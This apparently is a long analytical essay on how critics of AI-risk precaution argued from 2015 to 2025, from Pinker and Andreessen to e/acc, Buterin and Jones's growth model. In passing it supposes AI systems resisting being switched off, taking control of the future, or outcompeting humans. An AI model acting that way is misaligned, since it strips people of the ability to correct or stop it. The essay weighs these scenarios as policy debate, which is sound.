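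In a lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) distinguished intelligence from autonomy. Etzioni said that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, couldn't even decide to play another game. A computer virus isn't intelligent, but it is dangerous because it spreads by itself. The distinction is sound, but it only describes the programs people had built by then. To rule out the danger, Etzioni also needed reason to believe that nobody would build systems that were both intelligent and autonomous, and companies now sell AI agents for their ability to act without step-by-step instructions.

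### Faults that people would fix

Pinker thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would leave out of AI the kind of safeguards they already put into table saws and cars. He said they would test an AI before giving it power, improve it in small steps and keep a screwdriver to hand. His advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off was "Don't build one." In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he added that prophets of doom underestimate the norms and institutions through which open societies control technology.

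This makes the risk negligible only if tests reveal the dangerous faults, developers wait for the results, and people can still respond to any fault that gets through. In his 2015 essay, Pinker supported the last condition by claiming that progress was "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave plenty of time for feedback. His confidence in correction therefore depended partly on slow progress, though his argument about goals did not.

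Russell objected that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail and preventing it. Pinker was relying on these people's work while treating them as alarmists. Anyone who uses this denial to oppose safety measures has the same problem, because the denial assumes that somebody takes those measures. Etzioni was more consistent, since he wanted an "impregnable" off-switch on every AI system and legal responsibility for the people who make and use AI, though he favored regulating applications rather than research.

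### When cost was a supporting argument

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, nominated Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates for its Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) said that anyone who expected such systems to take over the world misunderstood AI. Six months later its president, Robert Atkinson, published a report that combined all four denials. It listed five "myths" about AI, the last of which was that machines would exterminate humanity.

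Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, answered that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make a sandwich. He argued that chips were improving more slowly and that machines were so unlike minds that human-level AI was highly unlikely. If it were built, he expected it to stay under human control, because people would never build it unless it was largely safe and its benefits outweighed its costs, as with "all technologies in the marketplace". That comparison is weak because buyers and sellers mostly consider what they themselves gain and lose. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades this way, while it poisoned people who had no part in the transaction.

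Atkinson also warned that fear would lead politicians to slow AI down. The cost of that "would be enormous": lower growth in incomes, slower progress in health care and the environment, and smaller improvements in goods and services. He recommended replacing the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", under which governments would assume that AI is good and deal with risks if they arise. He did want more public money for research on making AI safer.

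Atkinson put no number on the enormous cost, and he didn't need one to argue against the fifth myth. A number would have been useful, though, because he answered the first myth by saying that AI would raise productivity growth only modestly, like earlier technologies. Forgoing a modest increase in growth can add up to a large loss over several decades, but not over a delay of a year or two.

Pinker was more concerned with the harm done by alarm itself. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he compared fear of AI to fear of the Y2K bug, a computer failure expected at the start of 2000 that the world spent about $100 billion trying to prevent. He argued that people can worry about only so many things, and that false alarms can be disastrous, as when fear of Iraqi weapons led to war in 2003. This argument, too, depends mostly on denying the risk, since money spent on preventing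 a disaster is wasted only if the disaster wasn't coming or the spending wouldn't have stopped it.

Etzioni came closest to the later argument against precaution. In his 2017 lecture he raised the idea of a moratorium on AI and responded that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that America would slow down "at our peril". He also quoted his colleague Eric Horvitz's remark that the absence of AI was already killing people, and mentioned the more than 30,000 Americans who died on the roads each year. Unlike the claim that there is nothing to fear, these points count against a moratorium even if AI is dangerous. Russell's reply to arguments from AI's benefits was that there will be no benefits if the risks go unmanaged. That is true of a catastrophe that ends everything, but it doesn't show that any particular delay would prevent one.

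Some of the critics' premises about timing have held up better than others. Nobody in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and by Bostrom's demanding definition it hasn't arrived. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task from its own work. But Ng's "hundreds of years" is now very hard to defend, and the first of Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, seems to be appearing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments in AI research more efficiently than human experts. Faster progress does not refute Pinker's argument about goals or the strict claim of impossibility, and it weakens confidence in human correction only where that confidence depended on having plenty of time.

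## Critics who granted some risk but opposed a pause, spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Two public appeals soon followed. The first, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 31,000 people signed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research, and the use of systems already on the market, could continue.

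The second appeal was a single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023). It stated that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which they could do without supporting a pause because it proposed no measures.

### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

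On March 27, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, set out his view in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He didn't mention the open letter, which was only starting to attract attention. Yoshua Bengio, one of its best-known signatories, signed it two days later, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

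Cowen argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and no technology changed life radically. He thinks AI is now bringing radical change, and that war may end American dominance. He argues that nobody can foresee the effects of technological change this large, just as nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution and perhaps the wars of religion, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is much easier to describe than the way a complicated society holds together.

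He then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that people can't stay on the ground, because the quiet period is ending whatever they do. They can only choose whether to get something in return. He says AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If America waits, he argues, it might get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no hope of international cooperation when countries can't even stop the war in Ukraine. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

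Cowen is right that the world may not be safe and stable without AI progress. But AI is his main example of what is ending that stability, so he can't use its end to show that slowing AI would be pointless. He needs the claim about China for that, and that claim would be a reason against a pause whether or not the rest of history is speeding up.

He granted some risk, calling it "a distant possibility", and had funded some work on alignment. But he gave no probability and called every other future distant too, so it is hard to tell how likely he thought a catastrophe was. *AI risks* (Further or Alternatively, 2023) took him to be telling people not to worry.

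Cowen had discussed the subject three months earlier, in an online talk for the University of St Andrews. CEPPA's *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022) gives the date as December 15 and the topic as effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that takes AI risk seriously. He was more sceptical then, but he didn't deny the risk, though he considered nuclear war a larger danger. He could see the case for stopping AI if somebody had the power to do it, but nobody did, so he thought the real choice was whether America or China came first. He wanted America to proceed at full speed.

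Cowen already had both the policy and the argument from rivalry by December. By March, he saw AI as a turning point in history rather than one worry among several, and had added the argument from unpredictability. He had also become warmer towards alignment research. In December he suspected that it had made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about how AI could do terrible things, and he doubted that it would succeed. The most important change is that he now seemed to think stopping would be a mistake even if a magic wand made it possible, since in March he asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence.

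### Whether ignorance favours going ahead

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's post line by line. He agreed with Cowen about almost every earlier technology, and even about GPT-4, whose direct risks he found acceptable. He disagreed about what follows from being unable to predict the future.

He argued that nobody could have forecast the details of what fire would lead to, but somebody could have guessed that a species with fire would come to dominate the others. He thought a similarly broad forecast was possible for AI. If people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can be copied, he argued, someone will give it goals, and by default it will take control of the future. Many different sequences of events end that way, so the outcome can be likely even though each sequence is unlikely.

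This is a good answer to Cowen's claim that extinction is just one distant scenario among many. Mowshowitz is less convincing when he makes the more ambitious claim that real agnosticism should be frightening because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing people value. Developers train systems and keep the ones people want to use, rather than choosing at random from everything physically possible. Their methods may fail, but the number of possible arrangements is little evidence of how often they will.

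The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a related criticism in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He showed how easily the historical record can support either side. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has appeared about a dozen times in human evolution and its predecessor died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

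Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This has much the same problem as counting scenarios, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets 50% if the only alternative is survival, but less if survival is split into several outcomes. His own estimate of 33% rests on arguments about AI, as it should. Ignorance alone doesn't favour going ahead or stopping, so Cowen needed a reason to think either that catastrophe was unlikely overall or that a pause wouldn't prevent it.

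Mowshowitz answered the plane example by proposing work on a safer plane, even if everyone will have to fly eventually. That works only if the delay produces a safer plane and nobody else takes off first with everyone on board. To illustrate the risk of someone else going first, he supposed, without endorsing the figures, a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. On those figures, an American halt that let China build it first would have a Δp of −0.25, so going ahead would be better despite the 50% chance of extinction. Mowshowitz accepted that reasoning in principle, but he objected to treating the 50% as undefined and therefore almost zero, and he thought that assuming a deal with China was impossible would make one less likely. He also admitted that he had no hope of preventing GPT-5.

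The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen in person, proposed a third option. In For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he rejected both "Shut it all down" and "Just go for it". He called for a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines, along with self-regulation by the labs and independent monitoring. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of a pause, but it depends on safety research speeding up enough to keep pace with the models.

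### Aaronson's two figures of 2%

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, posted *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, during a year at OpenAI working on safety, including a way to mark AI-written text so that others could detect it. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

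A 2% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 160 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. But the reward, answers to all the great questions that have answers, is also enormous. Aaronson did not say he would accept a 2% risk for a better chatbot, or for only a chance at those answers.

His main reason was curiosity. He imagined a later model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, or find the true quantum theory of gravity. He also noted that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He worried that calling every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure would teach the public to ignore later warnings. A ban would require government force or heavy social pressure, which he considered dangerous in itself. He was also already pessimistic about war, climate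 change and democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help.

The absence of deaths was good evidence about the chatbots of 2023, but people who wanted a pause were mostly worried about later models. Aaronson addressed this in a later post, *AI safety*. He agreed that a pause would be urgent if alignment researchers' assumptions were right, but he didn't yet share them. He thought a slightly dangerous AI could presumably be recognised in time, so the main question was whether a new model might suddenly become an existential threat when the one before it had not been. Like Etzioni's canaries, this argument is reassuring only if the warning comes well before the danger.

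Some readers mistook 0.02 for his estimate of the danger, which he had not yet given. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% also. He gave a similar or higher probability to its playing a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

The first 2% is the highest risk Aaronson would accept, and the second is his estimate of p. Because the two are equal, a slightly higher estimate would have required him, with the same values, to reject even the bargain he used to define his cutoff. The figures also aren't enough to decide whether to pause for six months, since a pause might remove only a little of the 2% risk and delay only a little of the benefit.

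When the letter appeared, Aaronson called the idea of treating AI with extreme caution "far from absurd", and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. His questions for the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* included why they had chosen six months and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. The second question matters a great deal for the cost. Signatories wanted rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the Wingspread statement does. If nobody could meet that standard in six months, the choice would be to resume without meeting it or to extend the pause, perhaps indefinitely. An estimate of C based on a six-month delay could then be far too low.

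### Too costly, or unable to work

Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, put more weight on whether controls would work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a June report for the R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) called pauses "largely futile" because most nations would not agree to them. He argued that governments would not give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. He considered a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work".

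"Unwise" and "unlikely to work" are separate objections, the first about C and the second about Δp. If a measure's drawbacks are too large, its supporters can make it shorter or narrower. That doesn't help if the measure won't work, so supporters also have to show that the important countries would join and that others could detect cheating. The two objections weaken each other to some extent, because if other countries ignore a pause and keep building, the world still gets most of the cures and discoveries, though the countries that paused lose ground.

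Some past cases count against Thierer's prediction about treaties. Aaronson mentions the test ban treaty of the 1960s, which rival nuclear powers signed at the height of the Cold War. The Future of Life Institute said that societies had paused human cloning and some dangerous virus research. But cloning offers governments little military advantage, and a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect from abroad than a training run in a data centre. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for AI.

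Thierer also argued that global controls could create new existential risks, possibly bigger ones. They might deprive people of technologies that reduce existing dangers, restrict liberty or provoke hostility between states. Enforcing a worldwide limit on large models would require finding out who had the necessary computing power and how they were using it, and Thierer rejected mass surveillance as well as global bans. The danger of conflict was plausible, because the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just proposed a complete shutdown, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Thierer wrongly described those strikes as potentially nuclear, but Yudkowsky had argued for accepting some risk of nuclear war to enforce a shutdown.

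A treaty backed by air strikes could plausibly start a war, but a six-month pause at a few companies would be very unlikely to. Thierer preferred constant communication between governments, professional standards and informal agreements, while America kept up with its adversaries. This approach would impose little burden, but a government that would break a treaty to get ahead would probably ignore an informal norm too. Thierer should therefore have explained how much his own proposals would reduce the risk.

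### Whether anyone changed their mind

None of these three critics went from denying the risk to arguing that precaution would be worse. Cowen was already making the argument about China in December 2022, when he also had some sympathy for the case for stopping. Thierer had allowed exceptions to his default position for catastrophic harm since at least 2016, and he kept that default in 2023 when he wrote a report on the subject. Aaronson came closest to changing his mind. He apologised for anything he had said before the rise of deep learning that was "overly dismissive" of the doom scenario, though he thought most of his words held up.

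Different people had also become prominent. Ng, Pinker, Etzioni and Atkinson had led the denials of the previous decade, while the new critics were mostly writers who had never ruled the danger out. A change of speakers can alter a public debate a great deal without anyone changing their mind. Three prominent writers are far too few to show how common real conversions were, and Aaronson describes a colleague whose move fits neither account. The colleague had long doubted the doom scenarios but signed the pause letter because researchers could no longer finish studying one model before the next replaced it. Asking the same people the same questions some years apart would give better evidence, perhaps starting with the 80 Fellows who answered Etzioni in 2016 and asking them about the danger as well as the date.

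## Andreessen's two essays and the accelerationists, 2023

Cowen, Thierer and Aaronson all accepted that AI posed some risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen conceded much less risk and portrayed the harm from precaution as much greater than they had.

Andreessen was making the cost argument before the pause letter appeared. In early 2023 he joined an online discussion with the founders of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. According to the rough notes in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that failing to progress faster had a huge opportunity cost. He also complained that the precautionary principle gives the moral credit to people who fight progress. He was therefore already using the cost argument three months before he published his best-known denial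 of the risk, rather than turning to it after giving up on denial.

### The June essay, step by step

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, goes through five common fears about AI. He dismisses four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and then adds a danger of his own, which is China. His argument runs roughly as follows:

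1. Living things have goals because evolution made them compete to survive.
2. AI is not alive. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. So AI will never decide to kill humanity, and the idea that it might is a "category error".
4. Intelligence improves almost everything people care about, and AI will add enormously to it.
5. So developing AI is a "moral obligation".
6. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, but existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with them, and stopping AI would take a totalitarian state.
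7. The greatest danger is that China comes to dominate AI.
8. So the West should develop AI, and spread it through the economy, as fast as it can.

A category error is the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as a colour to Tuesday. If step 3 is right, p is zero for this kind of catastrophe.

Step 5 depends on step 3. The benefits in step 4 make C large, but that creates an obligation to go ahead only if C exceeds Δp × L. Andreessen never compares the two, and he doesn't need to if AI can't turn on people. But a reader who thinks it might can accept every benefit he lists and still reject the obligation, just as nobody would be obliged to release a drug that cured most diseases but had a 5% chance of killing everyone.

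Steps 6 and 7 don't depend on step 3, the denial of AI risk. If nobody can stop AI without a police state, a ban has either a tiny Δp or an enormous C, however dangerous AI is. The point about China doesn't depend on step 3 either.

In the text on the website of his investment firm, a16z, Andreessen supports step 6 by contrasting plutonium, which is hard to get, with AI, which is "like air". The comparison with air fits models that are already public. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained system) had leaked by March 2023, and nobody could take them back. But training a new frontier model requires a great many specialised chips, so the comparison fits it poorly. The accelerationists themselves worried about this need for chips. In the online discussion, the pseudonymous co-founder bayeslord called chips the most fragile point in the chain, because regulators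 could use them to slow AI down. If he was right, a government could restrain the largest training runs without watching every computer.

Andreessen also objects that the fear of AI is unscientific, and asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The second question is a good one, but it is a reason to develop tests for dangerous behaviour, which is itself a safety measure. His own claim that AI will never have harmful goals is no easier to falsify in advance. Researchers can test narrower predictions, such as that a system will resist being switched off or attack targets nobody gave it.

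### Baptists and bootleggers

Much of the essay is about who gains from regulation. Andreessen borrows economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers made fortunes from it because it removed their legal competitors. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if new rules kept out startups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks grew much larger after it passed.

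Regulation can favor incumbents in the way Andreessen describes, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more customers than a startup can, and it has more influence over the rules. Lost competition adds to C, and if incumbents get rules that suit them instead of effective ones, Δp shrinks as well. The banks are weaker evidence than he suggests, since a law can make a bank less likely to fail without making it smaller. The argument is also much stronger against licensing than against a disclosure rule that applies only to the biggest developers. It has no bearing on p, because bootleggers could profit from a ban even if the banned product really was poisonous.

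Andreessen extends the label "bootlegger" to anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for work on AI's dangers. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links meant to show people being paid to attack AI. It led to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits and some causes for concern. By the same standard, Andreessen would be a bootlegger too, because his firm invests in AI startups that would have lower costs under lighter rules. He says that impugning motives isn't enough and that arguments deserve consideration on their merits, but he then describes the AI risk movement as an apocalypse cult.

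Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the accelerationist account Beff Jezos, emphasizes power more than profit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded in December 2023, he warned that large companies and the government could form an AI cartel with "absolute power over the people". Fridman asked him about proposals that included independent audits, legal liability and a fixed share of spending on safety. Verdon called the fixed share arbitrary and expected auditing firms to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. But customers have less reason to pay for the protection of strangers than for products that work for them, which was also the problem with Atkinson's faith in the market.

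### A toaster that cures every disease

Andreessen writes that AI is no more likely to come alive than "your toaster". In the same essay, he expects AI to make possible everything from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. He imagines it replacing all existing human labour, and calls it the likely "control layer for everything in the world". Later that month, he told Fortune (2023) that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

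Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. He points out that Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other on the first page, then as an infinitely patient and compassionate tutor, and then as mere code again when discussing its dangers.

Andreessen can reasonably reply that capability doesn't imply goals. A system might be able to design a cure for every disease and still do nothing until asked. Pinker had argued much the same, and the argument is consistent. On this reading, the patience and compassion are only ways the system behaves, and the power belongs to whoever is using it.

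But the defence covers only catastrophes in which AI wants to harm people. Misuse doesn't require the AI to want anything. A system that understood biology well enough to cure every disease would probably understand it well enough to help someone create one, and Andreessen himself says that terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. His category-error argument therefore can't bring the total risk to zero. Once he accepts that people will misuse AI, he needs to estimate how much damage they could do, and the more powerful he thinks AI will be, the higher that estimate should be.

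An AI could cause an accident without wanting anything, just as a bridge can collapse without wanting to. If AI really becomes the control layer for everything, a mistaken instruction or a badly specified target could do far more damage than a toaster could. And if an AI can behave compassionately without feeling compassion, it can presumably behave destructively without feeling hatred. Its lack of an inner life is a reason not to blame it, but doesn't limit the harm it might do.

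Andreessen's answer to misuse is to apply AI to defence against hackers, diseases and terrorists. That may work, but only if the defences are in place before attackers have the same tools, because prosecuting someone after a pandemic does little for its victims. His recommendation to spread AI as fast as possible would speed up both sides, and he doesn't explain why the defenders would be ready first.

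### "A form of murder"

The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 is mostly a general defence of technology and markets, with a short argument about AI. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes Andreessen as writing that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. According to TechRadar, he goes on to argue that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, that slowing it down will therefore lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) interprets this as applying to any pause that leads to preventable deaths.

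Andreessen spends less of the manifesto denying AI risk than he did in his June essay, and he doesn't argue again that AI is safe. Hagy (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein* that he treats the fear of technology as a myth that "haunts our nightmares". VentureBeat lists trust and safety, the work of keeping online services from causing harm, among the enemies he names. 404 Media thought he was attacking a strawman, since most of his critics like technology in general and object to particular uses of it. That is a fair complaint about much of the manifesto, but people had called for a pause, and the murder claim is a serious charge against them if true.

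The charge holds only if, first, AI would prevent the deaths. Andreessen's examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. A driverless car needs software that is good at driving, so a pause limited to the most capable general models might hardly affect it. A new vaccine needs clinical trials and factories as well as a promising molecule. AI could also contribute to pandemics, because the knowledge that helps to stop one could help to start one.

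The safety measure would also have to cause the delay. If a company would have spent the same six months fixing faults or waiting for chips anyway, a six-month rule caused no deaths. Blaming regulators for every unbuilt reactor has the same problem.

Andreessen uses the word "murder", but most people think killing is worse than failing to save. Someone who buys a car instead of paying for malaria nets has not murdered anyone. If that were murder, funding a social network instead would be too. Andreessen's case is stronger than that, though, because a government that imposes a pause stops others from helping, like an official who holds back a lifeguard. Many people would consider the official partly responsible for the drowning, but his reason matters. If he had good reason to think the lifeguard's boat might run over other swimmers, he made a judgement about risk. He may have been wrong,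 even negligently wrong, but murder normally involves an intention to kill or something close to it.

Finally, AI would have to cause fewer deaths than it prevents. Suppose that each year of delay causes a million deaths, an invented figure. The hypothetical testing rule that was expected to save 80 million lives could then delay the cures by 80 years before it caused more deaths than it prevented. If the rule lowered the chance of extinction by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would be expected to save 80,000 lives, and a delay of about a month would cancel the benefit. So the charge can't be assessed without an estimate of the risk. Andreessen can skip the estimate only by assuming that the risk is negligible, as he had argued in June.

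If delaying a life-saving technology is murder, as Andreessen argues, then rushing out a dangerous one is also murder, and a developer whose haste caused a disaster could not use good intentions as a defense.

Including future people doesn't obviously help him. In Fortune, Rachyl Jones (2023) quotes his belief that the population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more" as humanity settles other planets. If those people count, a delay would make some of them live later or not at all, but extinction would prevent all of them from living, so L grows at least as much as C.

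### What effective accelerationism wants

The movement Andreessen had been talking to is newer than the fears about AI that it opposes. Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name parodies effective altruism. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that his startup had about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, and that Andreessen had named him a "patron saint of techno-optimism".

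The founders of e/acc, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more of that energy. They conclude that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then larger and cleverer civilisations. They describe capitalism as another form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They argue that central planners can't control anything so complicated, and that every attempt reduces the variety that lets a system adapt. They say people should therefore stop resisting and follow the "will of the universe".

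Two steps in this argument are weak. A forest fire also turns stored energy into waste heat very quickly, so physics that favours using up energy doesn't clearly favour intelligence. And even if the universe did tend towards something, that wouldn't make it good. One reader of the post asked whether a doctor should refuse to treat someone's mother for cancer because her body's nutrients were destined to return to the ecosystem.

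The founders have made conflicting statements about human extinction, so their attitude is less clear than either their admirers or their critics suggest. The 2022 post comes close to welcoming successors to humanity. It declares no particular loyalty to biological life and compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. It also dismisses the worry that the successors might be clever but unconscious, claiming without evidence that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones. Beff counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who think that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars.

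None of this is a wish for people to die, but it changes L, because someone who cares about intelligence in general would not see a universe full of conscious machines as a catastrophe, even if no humans were left in it. Andreessen promises to save human lives, so he can't use this reasoning without undermining his own.

By the end of 2023 Verdon sounded more reassuring about humans but less certain in general. He told Fridman that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside non-biological machines. He expected the market to breed friendly AI, as people bred wolves into dogs. But breeders could control dogs partly because dogs were less capable than people. Fridman raised the opposite view of the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks natural selection would favour AIs over people. Verdon replied that it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat humans working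 with AI, which doesn't rule out the risk.

He refused to give a probability of doom because he thinks the future is too chaotic for anyone to calculate one. But he also said that a small group using AI to seize power was much more likely than the scenarios he associates with *The Terminator*, and that physics favours growth. Both claims assume that the future is at least partly predictable. He then asked people who fear AI to give a probability for every step on the way to disaster, the kind of calculation he had just called sloppy.

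So e/acc supporters don't only deny the risk but also argue that precaution would sacrifice too much. In the discussion with Andreessen, Verdon accepted that more variety means "more potential for downside" but wanted it anyway for the upside. He made the same argument to Fridman when he called the benefits lost to a hard stop unimaginable. Bayeslord also objected to the loss of liberty. He traced his involvement to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered whether some technologies might be so destructive that only global surveillance and policing could contain them. Bostrom was exploring what safety might require in such a world, but bayeslord took it as a recommendation and didn't want to live in a "panopticon".

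### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, responded to the manifesto in November 2023 with an approach he called d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but disagreed that AI was just another technology, because it might produce minds more capable than ours. He also took the danger of extinction seriously.

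Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better ventilation against airborne disease and software that is much harder to hack. This could lower the chance of a catastrophe, or the damage from one, without making anybody stop work, so C would be small. Buterin's approach is more selective than Andreessen's plan to accelerate everything and hope that defence keeps up. But cleaner air would not protect people from an AI system they had lost control of, and some research helps attackers and defenders alike. In 2025 Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough, and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

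Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. He agreed that the best balance usually lies in the middle, but thought Silicon Valley had leaned so far towards caution that it needed a strong push the other way. Part of the case for going at full speed was therefore tactical and depended on where opinion stood in 2023.

Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On January 1, 2026, it reposted an October 2023 episode of its podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer listeners' questions about the essay, and introduced the episode as a challenge to pessimism about technology. The firm evidently isn't embarrassed by the essay, but the repost is only slight evidence of what Andreessen now thinks about any particular claim in it, including the one about murder.

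## How much extinction risk economic gains could justify in Jones's models, 2023 to 2025

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, tried to compare AI's benefits with a risk of extinction, which Andreessen never did. In an online talk hosted by Princeton in May 2023, Jones (2023) said that AI differs from nuclear technology because it combines a danger to everyone's survival with enormous possible benefits. He turned the talk into a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), that November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version (2024) a year later.

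Jones wanted to find out which assumptions the decision to shut AI down depends on, and did not claim to know whether society should do it. Much of the paper is about risk cutoffs. A risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile under a given model's assumptions.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, a benevolent planner chooses only how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. In each of those years, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ. (δ is a level of risk, unlike Δp, which is a reduction in risk.) To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount, c, for ever.

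If consumption starts at c₀, it ends up at c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u is utility, a measure of how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, with death counted as zero. Population size and the weight on the future multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

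Running the AI a little longer makes people richer, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. It also puts everything they have at risk, at a cost of δ × u(c). The planner should stop when the cost catches up with the gain. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives Jones's rule:

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by the utility of a dollar converts it to dollars, and dividing again by c converts it to years of consumption. Jones starts from a common American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

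That number rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough that further gains no longer justify the risk of extinction.

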